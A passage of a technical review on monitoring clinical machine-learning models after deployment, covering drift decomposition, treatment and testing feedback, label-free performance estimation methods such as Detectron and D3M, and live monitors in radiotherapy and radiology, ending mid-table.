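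These tests usually assume a model with few parameters, so they cannot monitor a neural network directly. Feng and colleagues suggest applying them to a recalibration model, which corrects the network's predictions. This makes the test practical but less specific. Suppose a network predicts a 20% risk for two equally large groups whose true risks are 10% and 30%. If the higher-risk group grows to 80% of these patients, the event rate at a prediction of 20% rises to 26%. The test may then raise an alarm even though neither group's risk has changed.

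### Splitting a fall in performance into two parts

A model can lose accuracy because it sees more patients from groups in which it was always weak, or because its predictions have become worse for the same kind of patient. Let $P_0(x)$ and $P_1(x)$ be the old and new shares of patients with input x, and $r_0(x)$ and $r_1(x)$ the error rates for those patients. The change in the overall error rate is

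$$L_1 - L_0 = \underbrace{\sum_x \left[P_1(x)-P_0(x)\right] r_0(x)}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\sum_x P_1(x)\left[r_1(x)-r_0(x)\right]}_{\text{relation}}$$

For a locked model, the error rate at a given x can change only if P(Y|X) changes, so the second sum isolates the relation. Suppose a hospital finds the following error rates:

| Age | Share before | Share after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
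|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 40% | 15% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 7% | 13% |

With the new age mix and the old error rates, the overall rate would have been 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%. In this calculation, the inputs account for two of the six percentage points and the relation for four. The split is reversed if the hospital calculates the effect of the new error rates first and then that of the new age mix. The order matters because the model became worse for older patients while their share rose, so part of the increase comes from the two changes together. Averaging the two orders gives three points each.

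When there are too many combinations of inputs to tabulate, the hospital can reweight its old labelled cases to resemble the new patients. It trains a domain classifier on equal numbers of old and new cases, then weights each old case by d/(1 − d), where d is the classifier's probability that the case is new. In the example, each older patient counts twice and each younger one 0.75 times, which again gives 9%. Reweighting fails when new patients have no counterparts in the old data, such as when the old data covers only adults and the new patients are children.

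The result also depends on which variables the hospital records. If it does not record the treatment in the marker example, the treatment's effect appears as a change in P(Y|X). If treatment is one of the inputs, the same event appears as a change in P(X) because more patients are treated, while the risk for a treated patient may not have changed. The "relation" part therefore also includes changes in unmeasured inputs.

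### When clinicians act on the prediction

Suppose doctors respond to the model's predictions by giving an existing drug, rather than a new treatment, to every patient with a high marker, and the drug halves their risk. The model predicts 45 events among 200 patients and 25 occur, as in the original example, so the charts raise the same alarm.

If a new treatment is standard for everyone, the hospital should lower the predicted risk for high-marker patients to 20%. But if patients get the drug only because the model predicts 40%, doctors could stop giving it when the prediction is lowered, and the risk would return to 40%. Feng and colleagues observe that when a model's predictions guide treatment, the more effective the model is, the faster its performance appears to decline.

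Retraining can build this effect into the model. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated it with 130,000 admissions to intensive care, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* reports that, at a fixed sensitivity of 90%, the specificity of a mortality model fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. It fell by 8% to 15% when the mortality model was created after the hospital had started using a model that predicts kidney injury. One hospital's models can thus damage each other's training data. The size of the losses in such a simulation depends on the assumptions about how often doctors act on a prediction and how well the treatment works.

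#### Monitoring untreated patients

A simple approach is to monitor only untreated patients, because the treatment cannot have altered their outcomes. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) study this approach and develop a CUSUM procedure with limits that adapt over time. They apply it to a model of postoperative nausea and vomiting during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their simulations also examine how excessive trust in a model can make its decline take longer to detect. For example, if doctors treat 95 of every 100 high-risk patients, only five are left for checking whether the prediction of high risk is still correct.

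Untreated patients may also differ from treated ones with the same prediction. Suppose half of 100 high-marker patients are frail, and doctors treat 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones. The model's prediction of 40% would still be correct for the whole group if none of them were treated.

| High-marker patients | Number | Risk if untreated | Left untreated | Events among them | Weight | Weighted events |
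|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 50 | 60% | 10 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Robust | 50 | 20% | 40 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 40% | 50 | 14 (28%) | | 40 (40%) |

The untreated patients have an event rate of 28%, so the model appears to overestimate risk although it is correct. Weighting each untreated patient by 1 divided by that patient's probability of being left untreated recovers the true rate of 40%.

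#### Adjustment, withheld predictions and surrogates

Feng and colleagues mention this weighting, a causal inference technique, in their paper on quality improvement. It requires the hospital to record every characteristic that affects both the decision to treat and the outcome. If frailty is missing from the records, the weights cannot correct for it. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of remaining untreated, since no weight can represent a group that doctors always treat. With a data stream, both conditions must hold at every time point, which Feng and colleagues doubt. If doctors gradually come to trust the model more, treatment probabilities estimated last year will be wrong this year.

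Feng and colleagues consider withholding predictions from a random subset of patients the best option statistically. Random selection makes the subset comparable to the other patients, even in unrecorded characteristics. The model can still influence the subset's care, since doctors may have learned from earlier predictions which patients to treat.

Withholding predictions can harm patients. If the hospital withholds them for 10% of patients, it needs 2,000 patients to get the 200 in the marker example. If doctors treat the 100 of those 200 who have a high marker only when they see the prediction, about 20 will have a complication that treatment would have prevented. Feng and colleagues therefore say the ethics need examination, and note that quality improvement in hospitals usually permits only minor departures from standard care. A hospital might withhold only predictions that rarely change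 treatment, but it would then learn little about the predictions that matter most.

For delayed outcomes, Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier surrogate outcome, for which developers could supply separate predictions. They argue that a surrogate used for monitoring can meet a lower standard than one used in a drug trial, because a false alarm is less serious than a wrong conclusion about a treatment. A surrogate shortens the delay but does not solve the treatment problem, since doctors who act on a prediction can change the early outcome too. They conclude that there is no definitive solution yet.

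### When only some patients get a confirming test

Doctors often order a confirming test because the model flagged a patient. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Every flagged patient gets a laboratory test, but only a random 10% of the others do.

| | All patients | Patients with a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Ill but not flagged | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 90 |
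| Healthy and not flagged | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |

Results from the tested patients alone greatly overstate how well the model finds pneumonia and greatly understate how well it recognises healthy people. Treating untested patients as healthy would not help, because it would count 18 missed cases as correct.

A change in testing can also look like a change in the model. If the hospital starts testing half of the unflagged patients, the measured sensitivity falls from 98% to 89%, although the model and the patients are the same. The share of flagged patients who are ill stays at 80/170, or 47%, because every flagged patient is tested. A hospital can therefore monitor this share, although it also depends on the prevalence of pneumonia.

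To estimate sensitivity, the hospital needs to test a random sample of patients without a flag. It then weights each tested patient by 1 divided by the probability of being tested. In the example, each tested patient without a flag counts ten times, so the two cases found among them become an estimated 20 missed cases, and the estimated sensitivity is 80%. With only two cases in the sample, chance could have made that estimate 0 or 50 instead of 20. If doctors choose whom to test by symptoms instead of at random, the weights have to account for those symptoms, under the same assumptions as for treatment.

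Deliberately choosing which cases to label causes a similar problem. To reduce the number of labels needed, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* suggests prioritising patients whose predictions are most uncertain, because models often perform worst on them. This can reveal a decline sooner, but accuracy among these patients is lower than in the whole population even when nothing has changed. The hospital should compare it with accuracy among earlier patients selected in the same way, or correct for the selection.

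### When the label itself changes

New diagnostic criteria can change recorded outcomes even when patients' health stays the same. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 10% of patients will develop a complication, and new criteria then include milder cases. Among 1,000 patients, clinicians now record 150 complications instead of the expected 100. This difference is more than five standard deviations and will look like a decline in the model's performance on a monitoring chart.

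Staff can check whether the patients have changed too by applying both the old and the new criteria to the same recent records. If the old criteria still give about 10%, only the definition has changed. The hospital can then decide whether it wants predictions for the new definition, which may require recalibration or retraining. This double coding is easiest around the date of the change, while staff still know the old rules. Feng and colleagues advise monitoring teams to follow hospital news and subscribe to mailing lists so that they learn of announced changes before the effects appear in the monitoring charts.

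Labels that depend on judgement can also drift towards the model's predictions. An assessor who knows the model predicts delirium may be more likely to diagnose it in a doubtful case. The labels then agree with the model more often than they should, and a chart of residuals can stay within its limits while the predictions become less accurate. Feng and colleagues describe an update to an intensive-care delirium model in which the assessors were not allowed to see the model or its predictions.

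## Estimating deterioration before labels arrive

While a hospital waits for outcomes, it has the new patients' inputs and the model's outputs. Several methods use these to estimate the model's performance or to test whether it has fallen. Each relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same since labels were last available.

### Accuracy from calibrated confidence

The outputs of a calibrated model already contain an estimate of its accuracy. If 90% of the patients with a predicted probability of 90% have pneumonia, a model that calls all of them ill is right for 90% of them. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas for a whole set of cases. With p as the calibrated probability and t as the threshold for a positive answer, the expected numbers of true and false positives and negatives are

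$$TP=\sum_{p\ge t}p,\quad FP=\sum_{p\ge t}(1-p),\quad FN=\sum_{p<t}p,\quad TN=\sum_{p<t}(1-p)$$

Suppose the chest X-ray classifier has a threshold of 50% and returns these probabilities for 1,000 X-rays:

| Predicted probability | X-rays | Answer | Expected correct | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Pneumonia | 90 | 10 |
| 60% | 100 | Pneumonia | 60 | 40 |
| 5% | 800 | No pneumonia | 760 | 40 |

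The estimated accuracy is 91%. Of the 190 patients expected to have pneumonia, the model finds 150, a sensitivity of 79%. Even with perfect calibration, the actual accuracy in a sample of this size would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

A network's raw confidence is often too high, so the hospital must first calibrate it on labelled cases. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) sorts these cases into equal-width confidence bins and records the mean accuracy and its spread in each bin. It then assigns each new case the mean and spread of its bin.

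The method assumes that the scores are still calibrated for current patients. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, proves that when scores are calibrated, the mean score for each answer equals the accuracy of that answer. It also notes that drift weakens calibration. Suppose a scanner change leaves the model's probabilities the same, but only 30 of the 100 patients scored at 60% now have pneumonia. The estimate stays at 91%, but the true accuracy is 88%.

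Calibration can drift for years without affecting how well a model ranks patients. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to separate high-risk from low-risk patients equally well, but their calibration worsened as event rates and the relation between predictors and outcomes changed. Performance estimates based on such models' confidence would have become less reliable.

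Covariate shift can also break calibration. In the earlier example, a prediction of 20% covers two equally large groups with true risks of 10% and 30%, and the second group then grows to 80% of the total. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) recalibrates each bin by weighting old labelled cases according to how much more or less common their inputs have become. Here the weights are 0.4 for the first group and 1.6 for the second, so the corrected risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 30% = 26%. The correction needs accurate weights and an unchanged risk within each group.

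### Prevalence from the model's answers

Under label shift, the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because only the mix of ill and healthy patients changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe how black box shift detection uses the confusion matrix, a table of predicted against true classes, to estimate the new mix. For two classes, the method has three steps:

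1. Measure sensitivity and specificity on old labelled cases.
2. Record the share q of new cases that the model calls positive.
3. Solve for the prevalence π that would produce this share:

$$q=\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\pi=\frac{q-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity classifies 17% of patients as positive when the prevalence is 10%. If this share rises to 24%, the estimated prevalence is (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 20%. The hospital can then calculate that expected accuracy falls slightly, from 89% to 88%, while the expected share of positive predictions that are correct rises from 47% to 67%. It can also use the new prevalence to correct the predicted probabilities. In the outbreak, multiplying each patient's predicted odds by 2.25 changes the outdated 50% to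 the correct 69%.

With more than two classes, the equation becomes q = Cπ, where each column of the matrix C gives the distribution of the model's predictions for one true class, and the solution is π = C⁻¹q. The estimate is unstable if the model barely separates the classes. With 1,000 new cases and a true prevalence of 20%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for the model above but 8 points for a model with 60% sensitivity and specificity, even if each model's sensitivity and specificity are known exactly.

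The method's output doesn't show when its assumption is wrong. If a new scanner lowers specificity from 90% to 82% while the prevalence stays at 10%, the model also classifies 24% of patients as positive. The hospital would conclude that pneumonia had doubled and that 67% of positive results were correct, when the true share is 33%. A test on image features could detect the change of scanner, as in Roschewitz and colleagues' procedure.

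### Models trained to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, look for changes that could make a model unreliable. Their test, Detectron, asks whether another model could fit the old data equally well but answer differently on the new cases. If it could, the old data do not determine the right answers there. The steps are:

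1. Start with the deployed model f, its labelled training data P and a small set Q of unlabelled new cases.
2. Train a copy g to give the correct answers on P and to contradict f on Q.
3. Remove the new cases on which g contradicts f, and train another copy on the rest. Use at most five copies.
4. Calculate the disagreement rate, the share of new cases on which at least one copy contradicted f.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 sets of unseen old cases, each as large as Q. Raise an alarm if the new rate exceeds 95% of the old ones.

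The copies minimise the average of this loss over all cases:

$$\sum_{P}\ell\big(g(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{Q}\tilde\ell\big(g(x),f(x)\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{|Q|+1}$$

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, and $\tilde\ell$ is low when g gives little probability to f's answer. With two classes, minimizing $\tilde\ell$ amounts to training g on the opposite of f's label. For 20 new cases, λ is 1/21, so disagreeing with f on all of them counts for less than one correct answer on the old data. The copy should therefore disagree with f only where doing so has almost no effect on how well it fits the old data.

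A large network can eventually memorise the new cases and predict differently from f on all of them, whether or not the data have shifted. Ginsberg and colleagues prevent this by stopping training early, for example when accuracy on held-out old data falls by more than 5%. A variant of the test averages the probabilities from f and the copies, then compares the entropy (uncertainty) of these averages between new and old cases.

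Detectron needs the training data and has to train new models for every batch. Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring) to avoid both. The developer trains the model with a last layer that returns a probability distribution over the logits instead of single values. For a set of m cases, the program draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from these distributions and records the highest disagreement with the model's own answers:

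$$\phi=\max_{k}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq \bar y_i\}$$

Here $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the answer for case i in draw k, and $\bar y_i$ is the model's own answer. The program first computes φ for 1,000 random samples of old cases. A new batch triggers an alarm if its φ exceeds a high percentile of these values. The monitor needs no stored training data, but a hospital can't add the special layer to a sealed commercial product.

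### Detection with 10 to 50 cases

Both groups tested their methods on two medical datasets. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, some with metastatic cancer. The models learned from three hospitals' images, and the new cases came from another hospital whose images had visibly higher contrast. The heart disease data describe patients by nine variables, such as age, blood pressure and type of chest pain. The old cases came from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new ones from Switzerland and Long Beach.

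The table gives the percentage of shifted samples that each test detected.

| Test | Tissue, 10 cases | Tissue, 20 | Tissue, 50 | Heart, 10 cases | Heart, 20 | Heart, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on outputs | 16 | 38 | 87 | 13 | 22 | 46 |
| Domain classifier | 11 | 59 | 59 | 15 | 51 | 98 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 42 | 62 | 69 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 97 | 100 | 96 | 24 | 57 | 82 |
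| Detectron, entropy | 97 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 88 | 100 |
| D3M | 89 | 93 | 99 | 38 | 25 | 69 |

Detectron's advantage was largest with very few cases. On the tissue images, it almost always detected the shift with ten cases, while the batch tests on outputs and features detected it in fewer than half of the ten-case samples. D3M's results on the heart data varied greatly between its ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. With 200 cases, it detected 99% of the shifted heart samples and all the shifted tissue samples.

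The comparison is biased towards D3M. Nguyen and colleagues allowed it a false alarm rate of 10%, but their figures for the other methods are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the stronger entropy version of Detectron. They chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts used in the test, and discarded runs with more than 10% false alarms on old data. A hospital can also discard such runs, since this requires only old data, but it can't tune a monitor on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

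The heart data may also violate the assumption behind both groups' tests, that P(Y|X) stays the same. The AUROC of Ginsberg and colleagues' network fell from 85% to 42%, which means the network tended to rank healthy patients above ill ones. This suggests that the relation between the variables and the disease differed between the countries. The tests could still detect the shift because the inputs had changed as well.

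### Do disagreement tests ignore harmless shifts?

Ginsberg and colleagues' main experiments don't show how often their method raises an alarm for a harmless shift, because every shift in those experiments lowered the model's performance. Their 5% false alarm rate applies to data without any shift.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a harmless shift, using records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on earlier patients lost little or no performance in the half-years from 2018 to 2021. On samples of 200, D3M raised few false alarms, and fewer than the comparison methods, although the article shows the rates only in a chart.

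In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in growing numbers of patients over 85. Performance fell, and all the methods detected the change. This was an easy test, since 0.8% of the younger group died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older group.

D3M may be less distinctive than its description suggests. Under the formulas used in the hospital experiments, the probability that a drawn answer differs from the model's own answer is 1 minus the model's confidence. If average confidence falls from 96% to 92%, the expected number of disagreements among 200 patients doubles from 8 to 16. The alarm therefore responds largely to falling confidence, and D3M can miss inputs on which the model is wrong with high confidence, such as the knee X-ray.

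The mathematical guarantee also does not ensure that the test ignores all harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues prove it for an idealised version that searches all models with a low error on the old data. They call a shift "deteriorating" if one of these models disagrees with the deployed model more often on new cases than on old ones. Such disagreement makes the deployed model's performance uncertain, but the deployed model may still be right. For very flexible models, most shifts meet this definition. If the deployed model has a high error to begin with, the test may detect harmful shifts hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however many cases it gets.

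The evidence that disagreement tests do not flag harmless shifts comes mainly from one set of hospital records that changed slowly. A harder test would use a large shift that leaves performance intact, such as the one at the second hospital in Guan and Zhou's tumour study.

### A student that imitates the model

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, monitor how well a second model can predict the answers of the deployed one. They call the deployed model the teacher and the second model the student:

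1. Run the teacher on its training cases and replace the true labels with its answers.
2. Train the student on these cases.
3. Run both models on each new case and record whether their answers differ.
4. Pass these differences to a drift detector such as the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart.

Suppose the student matches the teacher on 97% of ordinary X-rays but only 88% of those from a new scanner. The disagreement rate then rises from 3% to 12%, and the detector raises an alarm without any labels. The method needs only the teacher's inputs and answers, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product by training the student on local cases.

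Cerqueira and colleagues assume that changes that worsen the teacher model's predictions also make them harder for the student model to imitate. But a student may copy a teacher's mistake, as when both treat the dense bone in a knee X-ray as a sign of pneumonia. A simple student may also fail to imitate a complex teacher on unfamiliar cases that the teacher classifies correctly. In tests on 19 benchmark data streams, they found the method more conservative than others.

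### Labels taken from reports and early outcomes

Surrogate labels give some information about the target itself. For chest X-rays, software can read the radiologist's report and record whether it mentions pneumonia. But the radiologist may be wrong, or the software may misread a phrase such as "pneumonia cannot be excluded". *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* lists surrogate labelling among the approaches that still need research.

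Even fairly accurate substitute labels can severely bias an estimate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The report labels are correct for 90% of the ill patients and 95% of the healthy ones, and their errors are unrelated to the model's. They mark 90 ill and 45 healthy patients as having pneumonia. On average, the model flags 72 of these ill patients and 4.5 of these healthy ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 76.5/135, or 57%.

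The bias changes with prevalence, so the hospital can't reliably compare one month with the next. When the prevalence doubles to 20%, the apparent sensitivity rises to 67%, although neither the model nor the radiologists have changed. Shared errors cause the opposite bias, because a model looks more accurate than it is if radiologists miss the same faint shadows.

Early outcomes need their own expected values. If 40% of 30-day deaths used to occur in the first week and a model predicts 100 deaths within 30 days, 40 would be expected in the first week. A count of 24 would be a warning more than three weeks before the final outcomes are known. Only the 30-day outcomes can show whether the missing deaths were prevented or delayed.

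#### Correcting substitutes with verified labels

A small random sample of verified labels can remove the bias. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model's answer for case i matches the substitute label and 0 otherwise, and let $t_i$ be the same for the true label. With N substitute labels and n verified cases, the corrected accuracy is

$$\hat A=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\frac1n\sum_{\text{verified}}(t_i-s_i)$$

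Suppose the model agrees with 90% of 10,000 substitute labels. Experts verify 400 of these cases and find that the substitutes marked six correct answers wrong and two wrong answers correct. The correction is (6 − 2)/400, or one percentage point, so the estimated accuracy is 91%. Its standard error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 for the 400 verified labels alone. Without the substitutes, the hospital would need about 1,400 verified labels for the same precision. The gain in precision shrinks as the substitutes become less accurate, but the correction still removes the bias if the verified cases are a random sample.

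Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, combine as few as ten true labels with many unlabelled scores. They assume the scores in each class follow a distribution of a known general form. If the scores form two clusters, the unlabelled cases show where the clusters lie and how far they overlap, and the few labels help identify which cluster contains the ill patients. The method could give wrong estimates if the clusters came from two scanners rather than from ill and healthy patients.

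### Which cases to label

A hospital with a fixed budget gets more information by labelling more of the cases whose correctness is hard to predict. Suppose the model is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 cases, with an expected accuracy of 98%, and uncertain about 2,000, with an expected accuracy of 70%. For the most precise estimate, the number of labels in each group should be proportional to

$$N_g\sqrt{a_g(1-a_g)}$$

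where $N_g$ is the size of group g and $a_g$ its expected accuracy. With 400 labels, this gives about 220 for the confident group and 180 for the uncertain one.

The hospital should choose cases at random within each group and weight the two accuracies by group size, which gives 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70% = 92.4%. A plain average of the 400 labelled cases would give 85%, because uncertain cases are overrepresented. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.3 for 400 cases drawn at random from all 10,000. A simple random sample would need about 680 labels to reach the same precision.

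Labelling only the uncertain cases would be risky because it would miss any decline in the confident group. If accuracy in that group fell from 98% to 90%, overall accuracy would drop by more than six points. Cases flagged by an OOD detector or a disagreement test can form a third group. In Ginsberg and colleagues' experiments on photographs, accuracy was higher once they removed the cases on which the copies disagreed, so those cases contained a larger share of errors.

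### Concept shift and the need for true labels

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) states that without labels, a change in P(Y|X) is detectable only if P(X) changes too. In the earlier blood-marker example, a new treatment lowers the risk of high-marker patients from 40% to 20% without changing the inputs. If the model flags all high-marker patients, who make up half of the total, it still flags half of all patients after the change, but the share of flagged patients who have the outcome falls from 40% to 20%.

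| Quantity | Before the treatment | Label-free estimate after | True value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from confidence | 67.5% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Event rate, from the model's answers | 22.5% | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Both estimates are wrong by ten points. Disagreement tests fail as well, because copies trained on the old labels can't be made to disagree more on the new patients than on the old ones. The student and the teacher also differ as often as before, because they receive the same kinds of inputs. Early outcomes and labels taken from reports can reveal the change if they reflect the treatment's effect and their own errors stay the same.

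Regularly collecting a small number of true labels fills this gap. If the hospital follows up five randomly chosen patients a day, it will have enrolled 200 after 40 days, enough to detect this change once their outcomes are known. The hospital can use the same labels to recheck the model's calibration, sensitivity and specificity, and the error rate of any substitute labels. Patients flagged by a monitor can't replace this random sample, because the monitor may not flag anyone whose risk has changed.

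## Monitors in hospitals: results, alarms and regulators' requests

Most monitoring results on clinical data come from replays, in which researchers feed a hospital's stored cases to a monitor in their original order. Davis and colleagues did this with ten years of surgical records, and Kore and colleagues did it with pandemic X-rays. Other studies are simulations, in which researchers also choose or alter the cases, as in the 60-day streams of the FDA control-chart framework. A live monitor runs while clinicians treat the patients, so staff can investigate an alarm while its cause is still present. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) found only a few reports on live monitoring in radiology.

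### A live monitor in radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the target and the organs they want to spare on a scan. At the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, neural networks draw many of these outlines and clinicians correct them. Most of the networks are part of RayStation, a commercial planning program. van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, built a monitor that tracks the corrections:

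1. Save the network's outlines as soon as it has drawn them, and save the final outlines when the oncologist approves the plan.
2. Compare the two versions using four measures: the Dice score, a Dice score for surfaces that tolerates deviations of 3 millimetres, the distance between the surfaces (95th percentile), and the length of outline that staff redrew.
3. Plot each measure over time for each organ. The control limits lie two standard deviations from the mean or, if the values are not normally distributed, at the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles.
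4. Report an outlier if at least three of the four measures lie outside their limits. Report a trend shift if nine successive values of any measure lie on the same side of the target (the mean or median), and a trend drift if six successive values rise or fall.

An outlier in this system is an unusually large or small correction, which need not come from an out-of-distribution patient. In the six months from 28 August 2024, the monitor recorded 3,093 outlines from 545 treatment plans.

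| Alarm | Number | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 93 | 88 unusually large corrections and 5 unusually small ones; 12 of the 93 were human errors |
| Trend shift | 16 | 4 for the humerus (upper arm bone) after a software upgrade; 12 temporary deviations |
| Trend drift | 1 | Staff redrew more of the brainstem outline seven times in a row, but the moving average stayed within its limits |

The humerus alarms are the most convincing result. The hospital upgraded RayStation 15 weeks after logging began. The monitor detected no trend shifts for the humerus before the upgrade and four after it, and the moving average moved outside its control limits. Clinicians noticed the same decline in their daily work. Outliers for the heart became rarer after the upgrade, so a hospital that checks only one organ after an update could reach the wrong conclusion about the others. Running both versions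 on the same scans would confirm that the upgrade was the cause.

The other counts are harder to interpret. van Acht and colleagues calculated the control limits from the hospital's own monitoring data, so a few per cent of values would fall outside them however good the networks were, and the outlier rate of 3.0% does not measure the networks' quality. Chance could also explain many of the temporary trend shifts. If values are independent, a run of nine on the same side of the median occurs about once every 500 values, which would give about six false alarms per measure among 3,093 outlines. A small tolerance around the target makes such alarms rarer, but using four measures makes them more frequent.

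Corrections are also an imperfect substitute for labels. Clinicians accepted every outline of the right femoral head (the top of the thigh bone) unchanged, but only 1.9% of the brainstem outlines. The hospital had told them not to spend much time on changes without clinical effect, so an unchanged outline may be accurate or may contain errors that don't matter clinically. If clinicians trusted the networks too much, they would correct less and the charts would appear to show improvement. Van Acht and colleagues did not measure the monitor's sensitivity or specificity. RaySearch, the maker of RayStation, supported their work with a grant.

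Luis and colleagues mention three other operational programmes. The Mayo Clinic checks usage, failures, data drift and user feedback daily, weekly and annually, with automated alerts. Stanford monitors whether its systems work, how well they perform and what effect they have, and has made this monitoring part of its formal governance. Unilabs, a diagnostics company, tracks technical reliability and how readers interact with the AI.

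### A replay in Toronto and a simulation in Britain

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri and colleagues (2025) replayed health records from seven Toronto hospitals to test a monitor that needed no labels. The models being monitored predicted death in hospital within two weeks. The monitor detected harmful shifts, meaning those that lower a model's performance, between patient groups and between types of hospital. During the COVID-19 pandemic, updating a model when the monitor detected drift improved the model's predictions.

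A replay lets researchers compare several update strategies on the same patients, which is impossible in live operation. However, it doesn't test whether staff would have noticed the alarm, agreed on its cause and collected enough outcomes in time to update the model.

FAMOS is closer to a working product, but Luis and colleagues tested it on stored chest X-rays selected to represent different patients, seasons and imaging conditions. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The team installed it at two National Health Service trusts in Britain, where it ran two commercial X-ray models on 898 images at the first site and 564 at the second. The platform is federated, which means that the images stay at each site and only summary results leave. It monitored inputs, model outputs and agreement between readers and models.

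To check inputs, FAMOS reduced the features from a general X-ray encoder to 27 principal components and calculated Hotelling's T² for each image. It flagged 78 of the 898 images (8.7%), but the way it set its threshold largely determined this share in advance. Luis and colleagues repeatedly resampled the same 898 images, took the 90th percentile of the scores each time, and set the threshold near the upper end of those percentiles. Slightly fewer than 10% of the images will exceed such a threshold whether or not anything is wrong.

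Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, but their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78, or 85%. Of these 66, 43 showed poor positioning, 16 an implant or medical device, and 12 an artefact, with some images in more than one group. Staff can correct poor positioning by repeating the X-ray, but a repeat would still show an implant such as a pacemaker. Reviewing a sample of unflagged images would show whether these problems were less common among them.

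FAMOS monitored the outputs with CUSUM charts that compared each model's answers with the rate expected for the patient's age and sex. The charts tested for a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive answer. One model began to report one finding more often than expected and two findings less often, while the other reported one finding more often. Neither vendor updated its model during the study. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts. For example, monitoring 20 findings in two directions would take 40 charts, which would produce two false alarms on average.

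The third check followed four readers per site, each of whom accepted or rejected the model's results for 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the model was stable at the first site. At the second, the regression estimate of agreement rose from about 70% to over 80%, but no single reader crossed the control limits. The readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned when the model was right. The two explanations can't be distinguished because the study had no verified diagnoses.

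The study's platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second site's data too late, so the input and output results cover only the first site. A hospital investigating a slow decline needs records from before the alarm, so it should set the retention period before monitoring starts.

### From an alarm to a decision

Luis and colleagues did not test any corrective action. Suppose the chest X-ray hospital takes 200 X-rays a day, 50 on each of four machines, and its OOD detector normally flags four a day but flags 20 one Monday.

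Staff first verify the data by opening the flagged images and checking for duplicates, missing header entries and wrong body parts. They also run some of last week's stored images through the monitor again. If those images get the same scores as before, the monitor has not changed. In this case, the flagged images are genuine adult chest X-rays.

Sorting the flags by machine shows that 17 of the 20 come from one machine, which received new image-processing software at the weekend. The detector flagged 34% of that machine's images but only 2% of the others. The new software sharpens edges, which explains why the images look unusual, but it is not yet known whether the classifier makes more errors on them.

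Brady and colleagues advise institutions to decide in advance whom to notify, which actions to take, and how the model should operate while staff look for the cause. Here the hospital can withhold the classifier's output for the affected machine's 50 patients a day and keep using it for the other 150.

To judge the harm, radiologists who cannot see the classifier's output label 200 consecutive X-rays from the machine, and laboratory tests settle doubtful cases. The classifier used to have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

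| | Patients | Expected correct | Observed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| No pneumonia | 180 | 162 | 135 |

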